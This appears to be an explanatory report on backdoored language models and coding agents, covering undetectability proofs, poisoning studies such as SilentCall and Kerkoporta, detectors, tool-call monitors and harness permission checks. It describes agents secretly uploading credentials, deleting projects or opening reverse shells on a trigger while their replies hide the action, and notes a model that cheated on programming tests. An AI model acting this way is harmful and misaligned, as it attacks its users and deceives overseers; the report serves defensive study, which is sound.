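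In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) worked with models closer to those people use. They hid backdoors in trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the attack worked more than 93 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with the same kind of noise added. An auditor who had the untouched original would still see that someone had altered the weights, even if she couldn't tell whether the alteration included a backdoor.

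*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee of undetectability. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could gain only a small advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. The network must start with a fixed random layer that compresses its input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor produces pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is quite different from making a model run a command. The paper also reports that, for the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides.

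| Result | What the auditor sees | Models covered | What the undetectability proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Obfuscated networks and language models | Secure obfuscation; hidden signals in text |
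| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Trained image classifiers with added noise | A pattern-finding problem, sparse PCA, is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights, with unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No hardness assumption |

### Why real backdoors may still be detectable

The theorems show that some specially built backdoors would defeat every practical auditor, but not that a backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning would. Goldwasser and colleagues expected data poisoning to fall short of white-box undetectability because statistical methods could already find traces of it. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible is too broad if it refers to every backdoor. They give sounder practical advice that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party should assume it could contain a backdoor.

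Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoned data can achieve. Suppose an attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of inputs, each labelled according to whether it should trigger the payload, and the labels are the only route by which the trigger rule enters the model. If the attack works on new inputs, the training has learned the rule. A defender with a comparable set of labelled inputs could run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko writes the learned rule as

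$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x),$$

where $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires on input $x$. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from such examples is also too hard for the attacker to install with them.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. The backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data but did no better than guessing on new lists, and neither did the defenders.

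The result rules out cryptographic protection for a large family of attacks, including most of those researchers have tried on language models. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't, and the developer has no examples that set it off. Kaneko says those usually come from deliberate attempts to break a model or investigations after an incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, as Microsoft's Lazarus method does. Draguns and colleagues, whose work Kaneko describes, built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that even someone who has the weights can't work out how to set off the backdoor.

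These proofs of undetectability apply to a model that nobody has triggered yet. Once the payload runs, a harness can still record the command and a firewall can block the connection.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

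They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels, so the answer should still be $x+y$, but the program never receives $x$ and $y$ together. Each calculation uses $P$ three times, so it gives a wrong answer at most about 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which becomes more reliable with each repetition.

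The researchers prove that similar methods can remove backdoors without access to the weights when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Programming requests have no comparable structure. Nobody knows how to split "list the unfinished notes in this project" into random, unrelated requests whose answers combine into the right one, so the proof offers no way to clean a coding model.

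Whether further training removes a backdoor is less certain, both in theory and in the experiments on fine-tuned agents. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can modify any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it. A company that tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that it wasn't learning.

### What tuning by a stranger adds

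These difficulties apply to any model, but an auditor of an original release may have more information than the developer does. The developer doesn't know what data the uploader used or how the training went, and can't be certain which model the uploader started from.

With the training data, the auditor would know where to concentrate her tests. If a supposed programming model had been trained on thousands of records about bank transfers, she would know to test it on bank transfers. With the training recipe, somebody could repeat the training and compare the two models, but repetitions differ even without tampering. Tanveer's two GPT-2 copies had the same data and settings, yet their predictions diverged far more than the altered Phi-2's did from the original's. A small backdoor could therefore go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between training runs. An exact repetition would also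 require the same random seed and software, and the lattice-based construction shows why the auditor should choose the seed herself.

A trusted copy of the base model is probably the most useful of these. When Tanveer compared the altered Phi-2 with its original, the change appeared as a large outlier in the weights, although the model behaved almost the same on the eight prompts. But the comparison helps less with a fine-tune, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original throughout. Tanveer's scanner, which can run without a base model, labelled all 17 clean models in its development set suspicious.

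A publisher could remove much of this extra difficulty by releasing the data, the full training recipe and the hash of the base model. An independent party would still have to pay to repeat the training, and the result would still depend on whether the base model was safe.

### Whether a closed model is any easier to audit

People who favour open models could reply that nobody outside the supplier can audit a closed hosted model either, and on auditing alone, open weights do have the advantage. A customer of a hosted model usually has only black-box access, and a filter or hidden instruction may affect the responses. An auditor with the weights can run all the same tests and also record the model's internal activity and compare it with earlier versions.

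An open-weight file also stays the same. If the developer records its hash, she can check a year later that the file on her laptop is the one that passed her 10,000 tests. A hosted supplier can replace the model without changing its name, and then the $3/n$ bound applies to a model no longer in use. A supplier may offer dated versions that it promises not to alter, but customers have to trust that the weights are the same.

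A hosted model comes with an identifiable supplier and a contract. The supplier has customers to lose, can investigate an incident using records that users don't have, and can withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once, whereas nobody can withdraw the copies of a downloaded model. These are good reasons to trust a supplier more than an uploader known only by a nickname. They concern what the supplier is likely to do and who might pay for the damage, but don't show that the model has no backdoor.

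Hosting also exposes whatever the customer sends. As Matsuoka points out, the provider doesn't need a backdoor to keep the prompts it receives. The developer chose a local model because her employer's code must not leave the laptop, so a contract with a hosted supplier may not meet her needs.

She could instead run the original open-weight release, which many people are using and examining. She still couldn't prove it safe, but she would have to trust fewer people. If it wrote worse code than the uploader's version, she could fine-tune it on her employer's projects, where she knows who wrote the examples.

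## What backdoor detectors can and cannot find

No test can prove that the developer's coding model has no backdoor, but a detector might still find one. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that would defeat any practical detector. Researchers have mostly used ordinary fine-tuning to put backdoors into language models, and this tends to leave traces. The traces the developer can look for depend on what she has access to. Anyone who runs a model can observe its outputs. Someone who has downloaded it also has the weights, and may have a clean model to compare them with. Usually only the person who trained the model has the training data.

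### A backdoor that the replies never mention

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into a coding agent, then tested four ways of finding it. The agent works normally until the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year. From then on, it makes the tool call the task requires and a second one that uploads the user's credentials to outside storage. Its reply to the user describes only the requested work.

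The researchers used a language model to write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming tasks through a shell. They turned each conversation into a clean example, dated before the chosen year, and a poisoned copy with the chosen year and the extra upload command. The two were otherwise identical. The assistant's closing reply never mentioned an upload, because the original conversation didn't contain one. The models learned from these replies not to mention the upload, without any training designed to teach them that.

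The team fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in this way and trained some versions further with reinforcement learning, which had almost no effect on the attack's success. Each of the six versions made the malicious call in at least 99.6 per cent of 1,000 triggered requests, and 95 to 97 per cent of those calls came alongside the correct one. Under standard decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, no reply mentioned the upload. When the software picked tokens more randomly, fewer than 0.4 per cent of replies did. An unaltered Qwen model, given the same upload in its record, mentioned it in over 90 per cent of replies.

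The developer could read every reply from such a model without finding the backdoor, but a log of its tool calls might reveal it even before the chosen year, because five of the six versions also made the malicious call between two and six times in 1,000 requests without the trigger.

Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, which a careful user might notice but would probably attribute to fine-tuning.

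Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent, although their training losses were almost equal.

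Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned records to make a shop agent leak data. SilentCall needed more, probably in part because its clean and poisoned requests differed only in the year, a small detail for a model to pick out of a long context.

The number of clean examples also affected how well the backdoors were hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared in no more than 2 per cent of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer. These limits offer the developer little protection, because whoever fine-tuned her model chose all the examples.

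### Watching the outputs

A backdoored agent's malicious tool call can't do harm until it runs. A program between the model and its tools can inspect each call before then, without access to the model's weights.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. First, a small 66-million-parameter classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. They trained it on 11,671 labelled calls, none of which contained the SilentCall payload. A larger language model then checks each critical call against the surrounding conversation to determine whether the user's request warranted it.

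On a pool of 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35 per cent of the legitimate ones. Adding a judge with two billion parameters cut the false-positive rate to 1.73 per cent while still catching every malicious call, and took about half a second per call on average. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano had a lower false-positive rate, 0.67 per cent, but took almost two seconds. A judge with 0.8 billion parameters wrongly cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

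A rate of 1.73 per cent means about 17 false alarms in every 1,000 legitimate calls. If the developer's agent makes 300 calls a day, she would have about five to review, which is tolerable. A company with 1,000 such agents would have about 5,000 a day, and its staff might start approving them without reading them.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because all the malicious calls, roughly a third of the pool, were the same command in different conversations. The storage location's name also contained an abbreviation of "exfiltration", which may have helped the monitor. The result shows that the monitor recognises one suspicious upload whatever the surrounding conversation, but not how well it would detect a less obvious one. In another test, the guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues tried on a backdoored web agent stopped very few leaks.

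Alignment benchmarks, which also need only a model's outputs, failed to detect the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the poisoned models with models trained on the clean half of the data, using four tests of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On the refusal test, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. One bias test showed a sizeable gap, but only for the larger model, and the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause. These benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary requests, on which the backdoor has almost no effect.

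### Searching a downloaded model

With the weights on her own machine, the developer can run the model in ways its publisher never intended. She can, for example, change the temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

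A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose the token that would begin a malicious call scores 10 points below the leading token. At a temperature of 1, it is about 22,000 times less likely than that token, but at 2 it is only about 150 times less likely.

Sampling at high temperature gives the tester a chance of seeing the payload without finding the trigger. At a temperature of 2, SilentCall's models made the malicious call in 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of requests that did not contain the trigger. Models trained on the clean data never made it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. Even at the lowest rate, 150 samples would include the call at least once about 96 per cent of the time. Ordinary testing would need about three million requests to have the same chance of including a trigger that appears in one request in a million.

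However, the researchers knew which command to search for. The developer would have to pick out a malicious call she had never seen before from the erratic output that high temperatures produce. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that their classifier could do this, but they haven't tested it on other payloads.

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training examples during fine-tuning. The backdoored models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

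The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

The output is long and mostly irrelevant, so the scanner next searches it for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

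The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each piece $x$ in front of a few harmless questions $p$. It gives each piece a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

$P$ is the set of questions, and the Greek letters are fixed weightings. A low score is suspicious. The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing a question. This term is small for a backdoored model's trigger because the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from everything else.

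The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A model that gives two words equal chances has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives a single word a 99 per cent chance has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A trigger that always produces the same reply makes the entropy fall sharply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer to the question very improbable.

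Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's replies with and without them. It flags the model if one of them makes the replies to different questions nearly identical. For models that may write insecure code, it looks instead for a candidate that at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama models with eight billion parameters, three of the trigger's five tokens were often enough, though a third model family was less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also activate the backdoors it studied, and that their position in the prompt hardly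 mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a more exact trigger.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Most misses occurred because the trigger was never on the list of candidates or did not score well enough to reach the final ten. The scanner did better than two earlier detectors, one of which found none of the fixed-reply models unless the researchers gave it the payload.

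All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile reply, so the 88 per cent detection rate shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models and is much weaker evidence about other backdoors. The last step checks for uniform replies or insecure code, so it also depends on having some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. Detecting an extra tool call like SilentCall's would need a separate check, which Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

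*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known payload and tried to infer triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Their method also depends on knowing the payload, and the developer wouldn't know it.

People who run the model themselves can also monitor its internal activity during use. Matsuoka describes simple classifiers that did this for models with known backdoors. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the classifiers ranked the two correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The method did not require knowing the trigger, but Matsuoka cautions that the same signal may not appear in another model family or in a backdoor trained to avoid it.

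### What a clean scan or an alarm is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a hub has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft's scanner looks for. Nobody knows the real figure. Before scanning, the odds that the developer's model is poisoned are 1 to 999. The scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models, and if it never flags a clean one, a clean result changes the odds to

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{5/41}{1} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}200}.$$

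That is a substantial improvement for a test that needs no training and no knowledge of the trigger, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the experiment. If half of all backdoors were of a kind the scanner never finds, the odds that a model has a backdoor after a clean result would be about 1 in 1,800.

An alarm is harder to interpret. The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-positive rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/13}$, or about 21 per cent. If 100 out of 100,000 models were poisoned, the scanner would flag about 88 of them. At the upper bound, it would also flag about 20,600 clean models, so a flagged model would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being poisoned.

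The real false-alarm rate may be far lower. If it were 0.1 per cent, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms alongside the 88 real ones, and nearly half of the flagged models would be poisoned. Establishing a rate that low with the same confidence would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Those models would be hard to find, since nobody can certify that a model is clean.

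The scanner's alarms at least come with a suspected trigger. The developer can put that string in front of a few questions, with no tools connected, and read the model's responses. Even with a fairly high false-positive rate, she would then lose some time but wouldn't have to discard a good model.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a hub that compares an upload with its base model has to decide how much change is too much. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For a given value $w$, let $F_s(w)$ be the share of the suspect's weights that are no larger than $w$, and $F_0(w)$ the same share for the base model. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

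$$D = \max_w |F_s(w) - F_0(w)|.$$

The largest change in any table of weights in the smaller Qwen model was 0.0067 after poisoned training and 0.0030 after clean training. In the larger model, the largest changes were 0.0410 and 0.0280, respectively. Poisoned training changed both models more than clean training did, but the clean version of the larger model had changed more than four times as much as the poisoned version of the smaller one, so no fixed limit would separate clean models from poisoned ones.

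The auditor has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe for comparison, and the publisher may have misstated that recipe. In their experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the clean model on the suspect's data with the poisoned half removed. A hub could do this with a real publisher's data only if it had already found the poison. They did not test how well the method works when the recipes differ. Boisvert and colleagues had tried another detector based on changes in the weights, and it flagged nearly every harmless task.

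Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the models' internal activity instead. They start with a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's exact base, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activity. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activity at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ the copy's, the training minimises

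$$\sum_x \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for the ones where their activity differs most. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also produce large differences, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

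To test this, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. One backdoor they had built activated when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. These scores would have given an auditor a good idea of which topics to investigate.

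Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups fill the top of the list. Random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The lowest result came from a model whose trigger was a fixed string, which has no related subjects that could reveal it. A set of questions that contained no dates would probably also miss a trigger that was a date in an agent's instructions.

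The method also found some hidden behaviours that weren't backdoors. It ranked the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although the researchers had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. But for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, it ranked neither of the two relevant groups in the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained one backdoor to avoid detection. This lowered its ranking, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. They tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, a range that suits the developer. Her larger difficulty is that the method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Every model, including a clean one, has a highest-scoring group, and without a false-positive rate she can't do the calculation that was possible for Microsoft's scanner.

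That scanner relies on models having memorised the poisoned examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they checked a backdoor of their own. They suggest using the scanner together with their own method, which can strengthen the evidence that the scanner looks for.

### When the auditor has the trigger or the training data

Knowing the trigger makes it possible to study how a backdoor works and sometimes to disable it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. An autoencoder approximates the activity $x$ at one point in the model as

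$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a fixed direction called a feature and $h_j$ is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given input, so researchers can see which few features become active when the trigger appears.

They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had deliberately added a harmless backdoor. After a certain phrase, the model continues an English text in French or German. In the version with eight billion parameters, single features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, with an F1 score close to 1. (F1 combines the share of triggered prompts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

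The features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. Removing a selected set of features from the main stream of activity between layers cut the rate of switching to French from 82 to 3 per cent and, in another run, the rate of switching to German from 92 per cent to zero. Elsewhere in the model, one feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the features found there had no effect. A company that deleted the features that responded to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

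This method is more useful after an incident than before one, because the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. They also trained some autoencoders on text that didn't contain the trigger, to imitate an audit by someone who had never seen it. The best F1 scores were still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at one layer, but the French score fell to 0.17 at a later one. Even with these autoencoders, the researchers needed triggered prompts to tell which features mattered. The developer would have tens of thousands of features and no such prompts. Larger models may be even harder to audit, as the autoencoders did not train reliably on a version with 24 billion parameters.

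A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent and asked it to rate the fine-tuning's risk from 0 to 10. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, query both models, write code and run a safety benchmark.

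Researchers tested an auditing agent on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each 20 times. The attacks included backdoors and a dataset in which only 1 per cent of the examples were harmful. Filters that check examples individually would have passed all the attacks. With every tool available, and a threshold that gave 1 per cent false positives, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the attacks. It detected 19.4 per cent with only the benchmark and 23.1 per cent with only the fine-tuning dataset.

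The combination helps because the agent can learn from the data what to ask the model. For one attack, Egler and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditing agent worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to send a dangerous question to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

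Egler and colleagues also had another agent review the reports of ten separate audits and give a final score. Given only the data and the two models, this method caught 49.4 per cent of attacks without a false positive, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit under the same conditions.

Some of the false alarms revealed real problems. For instance, a model tuned on examples in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, because honest tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety. The false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. If it were 1 per cent, and one job in 1,000 were malicious, about 5 per cent of flagged jobs would be malicious. At that rate, a provider could use the flags to choose jobs for human review, but not to ban customers automatically.

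The developer can't use this method unless the uploader publishes the training data. Even then, the uploader could leave out the poisoned examples.

### Backdoors planted by researchers

Most of these detectors have only faced backdoors that the researchers testing them had planted, and the rest came from other researchers.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Backdoors in the test | Who planted them |
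|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor, Pallakonda and colleagues | The model's tool calls | One payload | The same researchers |
| High-temperature sampling, Pallakonda and colleagues | Weights | Six versions of one backdoor | The same researchers |
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 47 models, two kinds of payload | The same researchers, except for two models |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean model | Eight models | The same researchers for four, others for four |
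| Sparse autoencoders, Antoun and colleagues | Weights and, in practice, the trigger | Two language switches | Gaperon's developers, including some of the same researchers |
| Auditing agents, Egler and colleagues | Both models and the training data | Eight attacks, not all of them backdoors | The same researchers, using published methods |

Researchers test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves because they can't calculate a detection rate without knowing which models are poisoned, and nobody has a collection of backdoored weights seized from criminals. They usually give these backdoors a payload that is easy to count, such as a fixed sentence or a single command, but a criminal would have no reason to do so.

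The tests also mostly involve backdoors that their makers had not designed to escape the detector. Matsuoka cites work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection. In the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against many of these defences, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most. These defences weren't backdoor detectors, so the figure doesn't apply directly to detectors. But whoever uploaded the model that the developer is using has a similar advantage, because anyone can run a public scanner on a model before publishing it.

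## How a model's output becomes an executed command

Even if the developer's coding model has a backdoor and has passed every scan, its payload does nothing until the harness runs it as a command. The damage the model can do therefore depends partly on what the harness checks before running a command and what it leaves for the developer to check.

### One tool call from start to finish

The developer asks the agent to find out why a test is failing. The harness sends the model a context containing her request and a schema for each tool, which gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The schema for a file-reading tool might require a path as text and allow a line number as an integer. The schema for a shell tool can be shorter because the tool needs only one argument, the command, as text.

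The model responds with a call that names the shell tool and contains a command to run the test. The harness checks that the call's arguments fit the schema $\Omega$, a condition that Syros and colleagues write as $args \models \Omega$. If the model has left out a required argument, the harness can return an error and let the model try again.

Checking a call against the tool's schema excludes almost nothing for the shell tool, since any text is a valid argument. The developer cares whether the call serves her request, but the schema can't test for that because it was written before she made the request.

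The harness then applies its permission rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these differ for built-in tools and shell commands. The harness's own code runs built-in file tools, so it can check the path and apply a rule to it. A shell command runs as a separate program, which those rules don't cover. The harness can compare the command's text with a list of patterns or run the command in a sandbox. Pattern lists are unreliable because many different commands have the same effect. Depending on its settings, the harness runs the call, refuses it, or asks the user to approve it.

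If the call goes ahead, the harness starts the command as a new process, usually under the user's account. The operating system checks whether that account may open a file, but it can't distinguish a command the user typed from one a model produced. The developers of Pi, an open-source coding harness, point out that any programs the command starts have the same permissions, unless something outside the harness restricts them.

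Finally, the harness returns the command's output to the model. A session can include hundreds of such calls, so most users rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A backdoor can make the agent's account even less reliable. SilentCall's models, for example, almost never mentioned their uploads.

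### What Kerkoporta's authors tested

*Kerkoporta* is a backdoor made by Syros and colleagues. The attacker inserts it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, then publishes the model and has no further control, including over who downloads it or which harness that person uses. The trigger reaches the model in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file. The attacker can prepare for a particular harness because anyone who runs a model in it can see the instructions and schemas the harness sends.

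The researchers used two Qwen models, with four and nine billion parameters, because both can run on ordinary hardware. They tested three payloads. The first deleted the project folder, an attack on availability. The second changed a shell start-up file so that the terminal would send every later command to the attacker, a breach of confidentiality. The third opened a reverse shell, which threatens integrity because it would let the attacker alter the machine.

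The trigger was placed in five open-source projects not used in training, and the agent was given harmless tasks that would lead it to read the affected material. An attack counted as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect. With one poisoned record for every two clean ones in the training data, success ranged from 84.1 to 94.8 per cent across the three payloads and both models. With half as many poisoned records, it ranged from 32.7 to 63.4 per cent. On unused tasks from the training collection, success was at least 85.9 per cent at both poisoning levels. An attacker who tested only on tasks from that collection would therefore overestimate how well backdoors trained with fewer poisoned records worked on other projects.

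In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poisoning level, the payload never appeared without the trigger in the five projects. In the remaining combination, it appeared without the trigger in 5 per cent of trials.

The attack's success also depended on the harness. The researchers had built the poisoned records in Claude Code's format, and in one comparison using that harness, the start-up-file attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 91 per cent with the larger. In Pi, the rates were 74 and 77 per cent. In Codex CLI, they were 37.3 and 63 per cent, probably because its shell tool expects the command in a different form. An unusual harness would give a user some protection by luck, but an attacker could prepare for it too.

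The models reason in writing before they act, and the poisoned training records included reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the payload. When the researchers left that reasoning out, the attack's success rate in the five projects fell to 1 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Where the attack worked, someone reading the model's reasoning might therefore have noticed it. Syros and colleagues cite other recent work suggesting that attackers could hide this sign.

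The researchers highlight a success rate of 96.2 per cent, which the smaller model reached with the start-up-file payload after a second stage of training. They excluded human approval from the study, so the figure applies to agents that nobody was supervising.

### Why long coding tasks needed a second stage

Fine-tuning alone installed the backdoor but made both models worse at programming, so Syros and colleagues added reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table gives the average score on two benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Figures in brackets exclude attempts that timed out.

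| Model and benchmark | Original | With backdoor | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 (42.8) | 24.1 (37.9) | 35.6 (58.4) |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 (51.8) | 38.1 (49.7) | 40.9 (51.1) |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 (51.3) | 35.8 (50.5) | 36.5 (57.8) |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 (59.2) | 47.4 (56.9) | 47.3 (57.9) |

The backdoors survived this training almost unchanged. The second stage restored the smaller model's performance, and it scored higher than its original version on TerminalBench-Lite, so someone choosing between the two by that score would pick the backdoored one.

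The researchers overstate the second stage's benefit for the larger, nine-billion-parameter model when they claim that it recovers most or all of the lost performance. The model's ordinary score barely changed on either benchmark, and on SWE-bench Verified it remained seven points below the original. It beats the original only on TerminalBench-Lite, and only when timed-out attempts are excluded. Those attempts probably include many of the hardest tasks, so excluding them hides a slowness that users might well notice and makes the model look better than it is.

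The smaller model's improvement came from the coding practice, and an honest publisher could presumably have achieved a similar gain without a backdoor. The researchers used the same harness, Terminus 2, for the practice and the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that harness and might not appear in Claude Code.

Earlier experiments on backdoored agents mostly used short tasks, in which the model made only a few decisions. In long tasks, small losses in reliability add up. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task. It would complete about 95 per cent of 5-step tasks and 61 per cent of 50-step tasks. If fine-tuning lowered its reliability to 98 per cent a step, it would still complete 90 per cent of the short tasks but only 36 per cent of the long ones.

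Syros and colleagues offer two further explanations. Training their models to copy another model's records can undo part of the extensive reinforcement learning the models had already been through. The copied records also taught them to reason at greater length. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model's timeouts rose from 46 to 92 after the backdoor was added.

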